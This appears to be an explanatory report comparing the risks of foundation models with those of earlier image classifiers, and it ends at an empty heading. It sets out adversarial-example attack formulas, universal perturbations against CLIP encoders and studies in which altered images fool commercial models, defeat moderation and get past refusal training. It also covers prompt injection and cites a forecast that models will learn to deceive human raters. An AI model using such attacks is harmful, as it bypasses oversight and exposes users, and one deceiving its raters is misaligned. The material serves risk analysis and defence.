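# Risks that foundation models amplify or introduce compared with earlier deep learning

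## From single-task networks to foundation models

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data, usually without hand-made labels, and then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Its examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work with text, and CLIP, which matches images to captions. Many governments and researchers use "general-purpose AI" to mean much the same thing. In earlier deep learning, from about 2012 to 2019, developers usually trained a neural network for one task on a dataset built for it.

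Single-task networks and foundation models share most of their techniques. Bommasani and colleagues point out that deep neural networks and the training method behind foundation models had existed for decades, and that what is new is the scale and scope. A risk of foundation models may well be an old risk of neural networks that now has wider effects, and telling old risks from new ones takes some knowledge of how people built both kinds of model.

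### A network with a thousand answers

The standard example of the earlier practice is an image classifier trained on the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team made this dataset. They chose 1,000 categories that did not overlap, then collected images by entering each category's name and synonyms into several search engines, in English and in translation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, voted on whether each image showed the object. Some categories needed more votes than others; five people might have to agree that an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. From 2012 the training set held 1,281,167 images. When the team rechecked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

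A network trained on this set passes a picture's pixels through layers. The early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones combine these into patterns such as a wheel or a snout. The last layer gives 1,000 numbers, one for each category, and the category with the highest number is the network's answer. During training, an algorithm compares that answer with the workers' label and slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to make the right answer more likely.

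The finished network can only assign an image to one of its 1,000 categories, with no option to return "none of these". According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), 118 of the categories are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The network still assigns a portrait of a judge to one of these categories, even though "judge" is not among them.

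Developers already reused single-task networks before foundation models. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, gives the example of AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network that developers could train a little further on new labelled pictures so that it recognised new categories. This is called fine-tuning, and developers still use it with foundation models. But Bommasani and colleagues identify the cost of labelling as the practical limit on the benefits of this kind of reuse.

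By about 2019, researchers had already documented many of the risks of such networks. Small, deliberate changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier give the wrong answer. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Accuracy fell on data unlike the training data. Models also picked up biases from skewed datasets, and Russakovsky and colleagues were already referring readers to a 2011 paper on bias in standard datasets. Attackers could sometimes work out from a model's outputs whose records had been in its training data. Face-swap deepfakes, made with deep learning, put people into videos in which they had never appeared.

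### Training once, adapting many times

Models turned out not to need labels. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text, all taken from the internet. Schneider reports that it matched systems trained on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's examples.

In self-supervised learning, the correct answers used for training come from the data itself. For example, researchers can hide a word in a sentence and train the network to predict it. BERT learned from exercises like "I like ___ sprouts", while the GPT models learned to predict the next word from the words before it. The missing word replaces the labels that paid workers supplied for ImageNet, so any text on the web can be used for training without being labelled by hand. To predict words well across an enormous range of text, a network has to learn grammar, facts, writing styles and a fair amount about what people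 use writing for.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers turn this idea into a product. They begin by collecting data, removing duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful material. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the data for its model Claude Opus 5 included more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and more than a billion images. The sources include a public archive of web pages, the company's own web crawler, licensed collections, chats from users who allowed it, text and images generated by other models, and physical texts the company acquired.

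The next stage is pretraining, the costly first round of training on broad data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model. A base model for text is not yet very useful because it simply continues whatever text it is given. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions.

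Adaptation is everything developers do to fit the base model to a use, and it costs much less than training the base model. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also have people compare its answers, then adjust it towards the ones people preferred. For mathematics and code, where software can check the result, they reward correct answers automatically. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, is also part of this stage. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says this later training aims at the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and mentions hired workers who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. Human judgement has therefore largely moved from labelling what goes into the model to rating what comes out, after the model has already absorbed whatever the web data contained.

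A user can adapt the model further without any training, so its weights stay the same. A prompt describing the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few worked examples, is enough to make the same network translate, summarise or add numbers. Researchers call this in-context learning. The wording of the prompt matters a surprising amount. Schneider cites a result that adding "Let's think step by step" to the input made a model significantly better on various tests.

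Finally, developers build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, content filters and web access. If the system includes tools such as a browser or a command line, the model can work as an agent. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or something stops it.

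### Five changes that matter for risk

Nobody has fully inspected the data used to train foundation models. ImageNet's makers could have people look at every candidate image. CommonPool, a public collection of captioned web images, has 12.8 billion samples, ten thousand times as many as ImageNet's training set. Viewing one per second without stopping would take about 400 years. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimate that it includes at least 136,000 images of résumés and that automatic face-blurring missed at least 100 million real faces. All of this remained after the curators had tried to clean the dataset. It is unclear which commercial models were trained on CommonPool, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

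Developers have not become much more open about their training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the team changed the questions and added companies. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. As of December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker of these documents, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but for which the researchers found none. The summary for Claude Opus 5 got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is about typical for the leading American companies.

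Many products can depend on a single base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models descend from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One IBM base model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of the eighteen models derived directly from it, most were compressed copies and only two had descendants of their own, so a large family can contain little independent work. Documentation also tends to be shorter in later generations, so someone who uses a third-generation descendant of the IBM model may know little about what it inherited.

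To make an ImageNet classifier do a different task, an engineer had to collect new data and retrain it. Anyone who can type can give a foundation model a new task in ordinary language, which is most of its appeal. This also means that the developer's rules, the user's request and any document the model has to read can all reach it as text, and the model has to infer from wording and context which parts are instructions.

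The output is open-ended, and it resembles what people produce. The classifier had 1,000 possible answers, and a tester could examine how it behaved on each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of only 100 tokens has $50{,}000^{100}$ possible forms, or roughly $10^{470}$. Most of those are gibberish, but the ones that are not still far exceed anything a tester could go through. And because the reply can pass for a person's writing, voice or photograph, it can do harm by deceiving somebody, a thing no label like "scuba diver" was ever likely to do. (Face-swap software could deceive too, but it made one kind of fake.)

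Finally, these models have a broad range of abilities, and they can take actions when given tools. Nobody specifies all their tasks in advance, so dangerous abilities arrive along with useful ones. A model that writes working software, for example, can also help write malware. A classifier's wrong label did damage only if a person or another program relied on it, but an agent with access to someone's email and files can act on its own mistakes.

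### Emergence, homogenization and a reply

The debate over how the shift to foundation models affects risk goes back to Bommasani and colleagues, a group of over 100 people centred on Stanford University. They based their case on emergence and homogenization. They use emergence to mean behaviour that arises from training without anyone building it in. Homogenization is the tendency of many applications to rely on the same methods and eventually on the same models.

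"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" traces two trends, emergence and homogenization, through about thirty years. With the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to do a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples, and one algorithm could serve many applications. With deep learning, networks also learned the features that experts used to design by hand, and one network design could serve many applications. With foundation models, many applications could share the trained model itself, and whole functions began to appear unplanned, such as in-context learning in GPT-3, which nobody had specifically trained for or expected.

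Bommasani and colleagues worried about the combination of two problems. Every product adapted from a model can inherit its flaws, and nobody has a list of those flaws to check because nobody designed the model's behaviour piece by piece. They did not think everything would get worse, though. They cite evidence that products adapted from a broadly trained model perform better on unfamiliar data, which was a weakness of earlier deep learning.

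In October 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that these were the right two themes, but that the Stanford group had not followed them to their conclusions. He defined emergence more narrowly, as a qualitative change caused by increasing a quantity, the way ice melts when the temperature rises. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for example, had appeared with a 30-fold increase in model size. Dangerous abilities could emerge the same way, and Steinhardt named hacking and deception. He expected deception partly because developers increasingly train models on human ratings, and a model can earn a good rating by misleading the rater.

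In his view, homogenization slows the response. When much depends on a few models and the data behind them, they are hard to replace, and known faults such as harmful stereotypes had stayed unfixed. He estimated that a new ability becomes ubiquitous between six months and five years after its first signs, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology.

The objection seems a little harsh, since Bommasani and colleagues do discuss forecasting whether models might come to deceive or plan strategically. Steinhardt mainly added an argument about timing, that risks emerge suddenly but are corrected slowly. His argument rests on a handful of examples, and researchers still disagree about how sudden emergent abilities are. Later events have supported him on hacking, at least. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and attackers associated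 with states now use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Both texts are now out of date because they concern models of GPT-3's generation. Schneider wrote in 2022 that the arithmetic of such models was mostly limited to adding and subtracting two-digit numbers. As of late 2026, leading models write software, read precise values off scientific figures, and can rebuild a web application's source code from screenshots alone, as Anthropic reported of Claude Fable 5. They also work as agents that operate a computer, search the web and divide a job among several copies of themselves. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on all of these in July.

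## How to tell an amplified risk from a new one

The claim that foundation models have made fraud worse needs a baseline, which could be the neural networks of 2019, a scammer with no AI, or last year's model. It also needs an account of how the harm grows. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, uses the usual definition of risk, which combines an event's likelihood with the size of its consequences. It adds in a footnote that the notion of harm presumes some baseline that the model makes worse.

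For a risk that many people face over several years, a rough formula is

$$H = N \times p \times L \times T$$

where $H$ is the total harm, $N$ is the number of occasions per year on which harm could happen, $p$ is the chance that it does happen on each occasion, $L$ is the damage each time, and $T$ is the number of years until somebody fixes the problem.

A foundation model can amplify an old risk by increasing any of these factors. An attack may work more often (likelihood, $p$). A fault in one base model may spread to hundreds of products (reach, $N$). An agent that acts on its mistake may do more damage than a classifier that outputs a wrong label (severity, $L$). A fault may also take longer to fix (difficulty of correction, $T$).

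The last channel is easiest to see with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already have. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

The formula is crude because the factors affect each other (a scam that works well attracts more scammers). But it shows that the total can rise even when one factor falls.

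### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and don't come from real phishing experiments. Suppose a scammer writes 1,000 emails by hand and they fool 10% of recipients, which makes 100 victims. The scammer then has a model generate 100,000 emails. These are clumsier and fool only 5% of recipients, but that makes 5,000 victims.

The number of emails grew a hundredfold and the success rate halved, so there are fifty times as many victims. A study that measured only how convincing each email was would correctly find that the model's emails are less convincing than the human's, but it would miss the risk, which comes from the number of emails. The scammer would do worse than by hand only if the generated emails fooled fewer than one person in 1,000.

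The result depends on the baseline, though. Suppose the scammer could already send 100,000 copies of a single template and fool 1% of recipients. That would be 1,000 victims without any model, so the model multiplies the harm by five instead of fifty. Defences also matter. If a spam filter recognises the mass mailing and blocks 98% of it, only 2,000 emails arrive and they fool 100 people, the same as the original number.

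Relative increases in risk can also mislead when they are reported without absolute numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that if deaths from heart attacks and shark attacks each rose by 5%, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths.

### When there is nothing to compare with

A new risk has no baseline from before foundation models that they could increase. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for estimating each step of a scenario in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimating what the models add. The paper notes that this works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no baseline.

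Most cases are less clear, and the answer can depend on how broadly one describes the risk. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or email, and a model that reads it follows the text as an instruction. This is an old risk if described broadly as a malicious input making a model misbehave, since adversarial examples did that to image classifiers, but the mechanism is new. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a foundation model's input doesn't explicitly separate the task from the data. An image classifier's input was only a picture, which an attacker could alter to get a wrong label but could not use to give the classifier a new instruction.

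The mechanism seems the better guide to whether a risk is new, because it determines which old defences still apply. For example, filtering out tiny changes to pixels does nothing to stop an attack written as a plain sentence.

### Two catalogues of risks

NIST's guide AI 600-1 lists twelve risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, but doesn't sort them into those two groups. It is meant to suggest actions to organisations, which have to deal with a risk whether or not it is new. For one of the twelve, the use of data and models from other suppliers, NIST does explicitly say that an older risk has become worse. Among its reasons are that the training data may be too large for people to vet, and that foundation models are so difficult to train that many developers reuse the same few.

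Being on NIST's list does not show that a risk has grown. The first entry is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, yet NIST reports that in the research available at the time, language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. NIST included the risk mainly because of what later models might do. This was reasonable, given that in 2025 three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons.

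IBM's *AI risk atlas* tags each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI, or new and specific to it. The February 2025 version has 52 entries, of which 26 are amplified, 17 are new and 9 are traditional. The table pairs some of NIST's risks with the closest IBM entries.

| NIST's risk | Nearest entries in IBM's atlas |
|---|---|
| Information security | Evasion attack (adversarial examples): amplified. Prompt injection: new. Data poisoning: traditional |
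| Confabulation | Hallucination: new |
| Data privacy | Membership inference (finding out whose records were in the training data): amplified. Personal information in prompts: new. Personal information in training data: traditional |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Data bias: amplified |
| Information integrity | Spreading disinformation: new |
| Environmental impacts | Impact on the environment: amplified |

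These labels have mostly stayed the same. In the summer of 2025, IBM still listed prompt injection and hallucination as specific to generative AI, and in records last modified in October 2025, it still labels evasion attacks as amplified. But some labels have changed. In an earlier version of its atlas, IBM labeled prompt leaking, in which a user gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions, as amplified; it now labels it as new. In a guide to AI agents, IBM lists data bias as an emerging risk intrinsic to agents, although researchers were writing about biased datasets in 2011.

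This is unsurprising given how IBM defines the tags. A traditional risk "applies to traditional models as well as generative AI", and an amplified risk "might also apply to traditional models". These definitions overlap, and neither requires a measurement. Each label is therefore a judgement, and at least two of them look doubtful.

Data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data, looks like an amplified risk rather than a new one, though experiments on how much poison an attacker needs could change that. IBM's *Data poisoning risk for AI* still called it traditional in July 2025. But the same page cites researchers who found that anyone with very limited resources could make a large language model give wrong answers by altering a few web pages, such as Wikipedia articles. Paid workers voted on every picture in ImageNet, but nobody checks the trillions of words used to train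 a language model that way. If one altered page can enter several companies' models and the products built on them, this old attack now has a wider reach.

The other is disinformation, which IBM calls new. Kapoor and colleagues list it among the risks that society already faced without open foundation models, and they seem right. IBM is presumably comparing generative AI with earlier AI, such as image classifiers, which could not write propaganda. Kapoor and colleagues compare it with everything people could already do, including writing propaganda themselves. Both comparisons are legitimate, because a risk can be new to AI and still add very little to the risk society already faced.

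Mock and colleagues have a similar difficulty, since their catalogue lists deepfakes among the risks specific to foundation models, although face-swap software was making them earlier. Hallucination is harder to place. A classifier that labels a judge's portrait "groom" is also confidently wrong, but it cannot invent a court case and cite it. IBM's label is fair if "hallucination" means invented content, but less so if it means any confident error.

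### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues offer a stricter method than either catalogue. They were writing about open-weight models, at a time when governments were deciding whether to restrict them, and about deliberate misuse. They ask for the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. An analysis has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, how, and with what resources.
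2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
3. Establish what defences already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, including by using models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of the two cases Kapoor and colleagues worked through was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search other software for security flaws. Attackers had long had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and companies paid outsiders to report them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They also expected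 models to help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

The second case, sexual images of real people altered without their consent, was also an old risk. People had made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier machine learning to produce more than 100,000 such images of women. But once somebody has fine-tuned an open model to depict a particular person, people with no skill can use it. The models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so nobody can take them back. Websites can remove the images, and authorities can act against models made for the purpose, but this does little about private or encrypted channels. Several incidents had already occurred, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable. In the formula's terms, reach and difficulty of correction had both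 grown.

The first of these verdicts, from February 2024, now looks weaker. It rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By July of that year, NIST was citing reports that language models could find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, and criminal groups now use general-purpose AI in their operations. The method holds up better, because its sixth step recorded the assumption, so readers could see when it failed.

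The steps also help explain why experts disagreed so much. One researcher may stop after the first step and report that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another goes on to the second and finds the same information on the web. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that the gaps don't make the studies wrong, but do leave them insufficient to show an increase in risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

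Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and applies only to risks somebody has already thought of. The second limit is serious for new risks. NTIA, a US government agency that adopted a similar approach in 2024, notes that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after the developer has released them. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, the agency could not conclude whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits.

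### The baseline that creeps upward

Critics object that the marginal risk of each release can look small while the total risk climbs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new model raises the yearly harm from one kind of attack by 10% over the previous model, and that developers add safeguards only when the increase is above 15%. No release triggers the rule, but after ten releases the yearly harm is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start.

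Alaga and Chen develop this objection in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found inconsistent use of the two baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other baselines in use, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. It also warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which nobody notices the overall rise in risk.

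Competition makes this worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes companies whose safety frameworks let them lower their protections if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The rationale is that this would add little harm because the dangerous model is already available, but each company can reason this way about the others.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the objection most bluntly, arguing that with only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply disputes this with a case of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%, and without one of the developers it is still 96%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about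 three percentage points. The reply's arithmetic is right, but the case is hardly reassuring, because each developer's marginal risk is small even though disaster is nearly certain.

The objection is sound, but it applies to a badly chosen baseline, not to comparison itself. Kapoor and colleagues expressly allow baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. A developer could compare every model with both last year's models and a fixed point before modern AI. The comparison with last year's models helps to decide whether holding back this one model would achieve anything, and the comparison with the fixed point shows how much risk has risen so far. NTIA also rejects the idea that it is wise to release an unsafe system because equally unsafe ones already exist.

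Keeping the old baseline will take some effort, because a fair test needs people who work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. For technical weaknesses such as adversarial examples, though, researchers can still download a network from 2015 and attack it again.

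## Altered images and other small input changes

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The team took pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the change $r$ that solves

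$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

where $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so they used an approximate search, which worked on every network and every image they tried. In one set of pictures AlexNet labelled everything an ostrich, though a person would struggle to tell the altered pictures from the originals. The typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065, less than 1% of the range.

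Random changes do far less damage than deliberate ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and about half still got the right label. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Some of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had not used to make them, including networks trained on a separate set of pictures. Among the team's small digit classifiers, 2% to 87% of images transferred in this way, depending on the pair of networks. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can prepare an image on one network and use it against another whose internals they have never seen.

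### How small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation and a much faster attack. They limited the change $\eta$ by its largest entry, so that no pixel value could move by more than a bound $\epsilon$. Most later work uses this limit. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. The attack is one formula:

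$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, for a network with weights $\theta$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. The formula moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it. This takes about as much computation as a single training step, but the attacker changes the image instead of the weights. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this method made one network mislabel 87% of a set of small photographs.

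To see why it works, take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The best change for the attacker is $\epsilon$ times the sign of each weight, and it shifts the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. A common input size for ImageNet networks is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which makes 150,528 values. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a bound of 8/255, each value contributes only about 0.0003, but together they shift the score by

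$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 47$$

That shift is enormous, since a lead of 5 for one category over another already means odds of about 150 to 1 in the usual conversion of scores to probabilities. If the signs of the changes were random and all the weights had the same size, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.12, nearly 400 times smaller. Random noise is therefore a poor test of security, which is consistent with the digits example.

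Real networks are not linear, so the linear explanation can't be complete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response bends more often when an image changes in the direction of Goodfellow's attack than in random directions, whereas the strict linear account predicts no bends. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the rival accounts, including one that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. This would help explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn similar patterns. The linear arithmetic still shows why an input with 150,000 adjustable values gives an attacker so much room.

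*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single faint pattern to photographs could make a classifier mislabel most of them, and that the same pattern often worked on other networks. Reusable patterns and transfer between networks therefore both predate foundation models.

### Attacking the encoder that products share

An attacker who alters an image to fool a single-task classifier can only change which label it picks from a fixed set. CLIP, which has no fixed set of labels, uses an image encoder to turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. A second encoder does the same for text. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Developers reuse the image encoder in classifiers, image search, and multimodal models such as LLaVA, which passes the embeddings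 to a language model that answers questions about the picture.

An attacker can therefore target the embedding instead of a label. If a small change to a dog photo moves its embedding far from where it should be, every task that uses the embedding receives wrong information. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, tested this on encoders whose weights they had. They changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 and used no labels. Their altered images fooled a classifier built on the encoder about 98% of the time, one to three percentage points below older attacks that used labels and succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The same approach also disrupted captioning, image search, object outlining and distance estimation.

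Silva's team computed a new change for each image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one pattern that would work on all images, and on encoders they had not used. Their objective is to find the pattern $\delta$ that makes the embedding of an altered image as unlike the embedding of the original as possible, averaged over many images and encoders:

$$\min_{\delta} \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{12}{255}$$

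Here $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are image encoders and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how similar two embeddings are. The team drew the encoders from pools of 16, 32 and 64 public CLIP-type models. Running the whole pool at every step would take a lot of compute, so the algorithm mostly picks the few encoders that the current pattern is least effective against, and improves the pattern against those. With the pool of 16, using a single encoder at each step worked about as well as using all 16.

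They then added the finished pattern to images from a dozen datasets and tested it on nine other CLIP-type encoders and four multimodal models. They define the attack success rate as the relative fall in a task's score, so a drop in accuracy from 60% to 15% is a success rate of 75%. The last two rows of the table are averages over the four multimodal models.

| Task | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
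|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (eight datasets) | 69% | 74% | 76% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 64% | 70% | 72% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 59% | 66% | 66% |
| Writing captions (MSCOCO images) | 32% | 37% | 44% |
| Answering questions (OK-VQA) | 26% | 33% | 33% |

The best earlier universal pattern reached 52% on the classification tests. Huang and colleagues reached only 48% when they used their own objective with a single encoder, so most of the improvement comes from using many encoders. Encoders are available for free on Hugging Face and similar sites. Many of the patterns look like buildings with scraps of nonsense text, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese.

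The multimodal models held up better than the encoders, though results varied. On photographs from the VizWiz dataset, the strongest pattern lowered MiniGPT-4's question-answering score by just 4%. The effect also weakens as the target's encoder becomes less like CLIP. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which tests visual attacks on agents that have to respect price limits, found in a preliminary test that its attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder but 52%, 45% and 39% of the time on three others.

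Foundation models can also help people attack unrelated networks. Without access to a classifier's weights, an attacker used to need a substitute network, usually one trained on the same data, or 5,000 to 50,000 queries to the target. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, needed only one public CLIP model, some public images and the names of the categories. CLIP can match images to category names, so it can substitute for almost any classifier. They tested the patterns they used to alter images on 85 networks, and in the best cases the networks gave the attacker's chosen label to 85% of altered ImageNet pictures. The patterns also worked on commercial image search, where they succeeded up to 84% of the time. Many of the targets were ordinary single-task networks, so CLIP made older models easier to attack as well.

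### Attacks on current multimodal models

The companies behind the leading models keep their weights secret, so attackers have to develop attacks on other models that also work on these. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made images using only three public CLIP models, then tested them on ten leading commercial models. Each image was meant to make the model describe a second picture, the target, instead of the one a person sees. Another language model compared the descriptions, and a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as success. With changes to the images bounded at 16/255, the attack succeeded on 77% of images on average, including 77% for GPT-5.4, 82% for Claude 4.6 and 81% for Gemini 3.1.

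That bound allows fairly large changes, and the results depend on it. On six of the models, the average success rate fell from 81% at 16/255 to 67% at 12/255 and 48% at 8/255. The results also depend on the attack. A method presented at a conference in 2025 fooled the same ten models on only 2% of images, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the models were robust.

Accuracy on questions about the altered pictures fell from 61% to 16%, averaged over six models. Asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably prevent this, and on GPT-5.5 high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%. Longer reasoning still starts from an embedding that is already wrong. In the test with the most practical relevance, on moderation, Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures were unsafe, for example because they showed violence. GPT-5.5 caught 76% of the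 unsafe pictures before the attack and 9% after it, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 66% to 1%. The models described violent scenes as people walking near a wall, or as a decorated kitchen.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives similar examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These examples show that the attack can work despite any processing the companies' websites apply to uploaded images, but they were selected, so they don't show how often it works.

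Better models have not been reliably sturdier ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared open-weight models on questions about slightly altered images and found that resistance to attack did not necessarily follow scores on standard benchmarks. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the loss of accuracy levelled off at around ten percentage points as the changes grew. (The attacker there only wanted wrong answers, while Nie and colleagues wanted a particular wrong description and had a stronger method for getting it.)

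### Pictures against trained refusals

An altered image can also make a language model write text that it would otherwise refuse to write. Adversarial examples are an older technique, but this use of them is new because classifiers did not refuse requests.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, first tried attacking a chatbot through text. They let two existing attack programs alter up to 30 tokens of a conversation with Vicuna, whose training discouraged harmful output, and counted how often it produced a chosen toxic phrase. The better program succeeded 8% of the time. To find out whether the chatbot was robust or the attack was weak, they used an older model, GPT-2, to build test cases for which brute-force search had already found a working input. The better program found one in only 11% of these cases, so its failures against Vicuna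 were little evidence that the chatbot was robust.

Text is hard to attack in this way because it comes in separate units. An attacker can't make a word 3% more like another word, so the gradient points towards inputs that don't exist. Pixel values, however, can change in tiny steps. In the open multimodal models of 2023, one component converted the picture's embeddings into the same kind of input that the language model received for words. An attacker could therefore use gradients to adjust the pixels so that the answer began harmfully, and the model tended to continue in the same way.

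Carlini and colleagues searched for images that would make open models produce a chosen toxic output. With full access to the weights and up to 500 search steps per case, they succeeded in 100% of cases on every model they tried. Most of the outputs were insults and swear words. The experiment showed that safety training on text did not protect the models against images. It can't show how dangerous this was in practice, because the models were small and had little dangerous knowledge.

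Those models are long out of date, but the weakness has not disappeared. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8, with attacks that combine pictures and text. It found that some of the attacks got past safety training, with success rates that varied widely between models and methods.

### Changes that nobody designed

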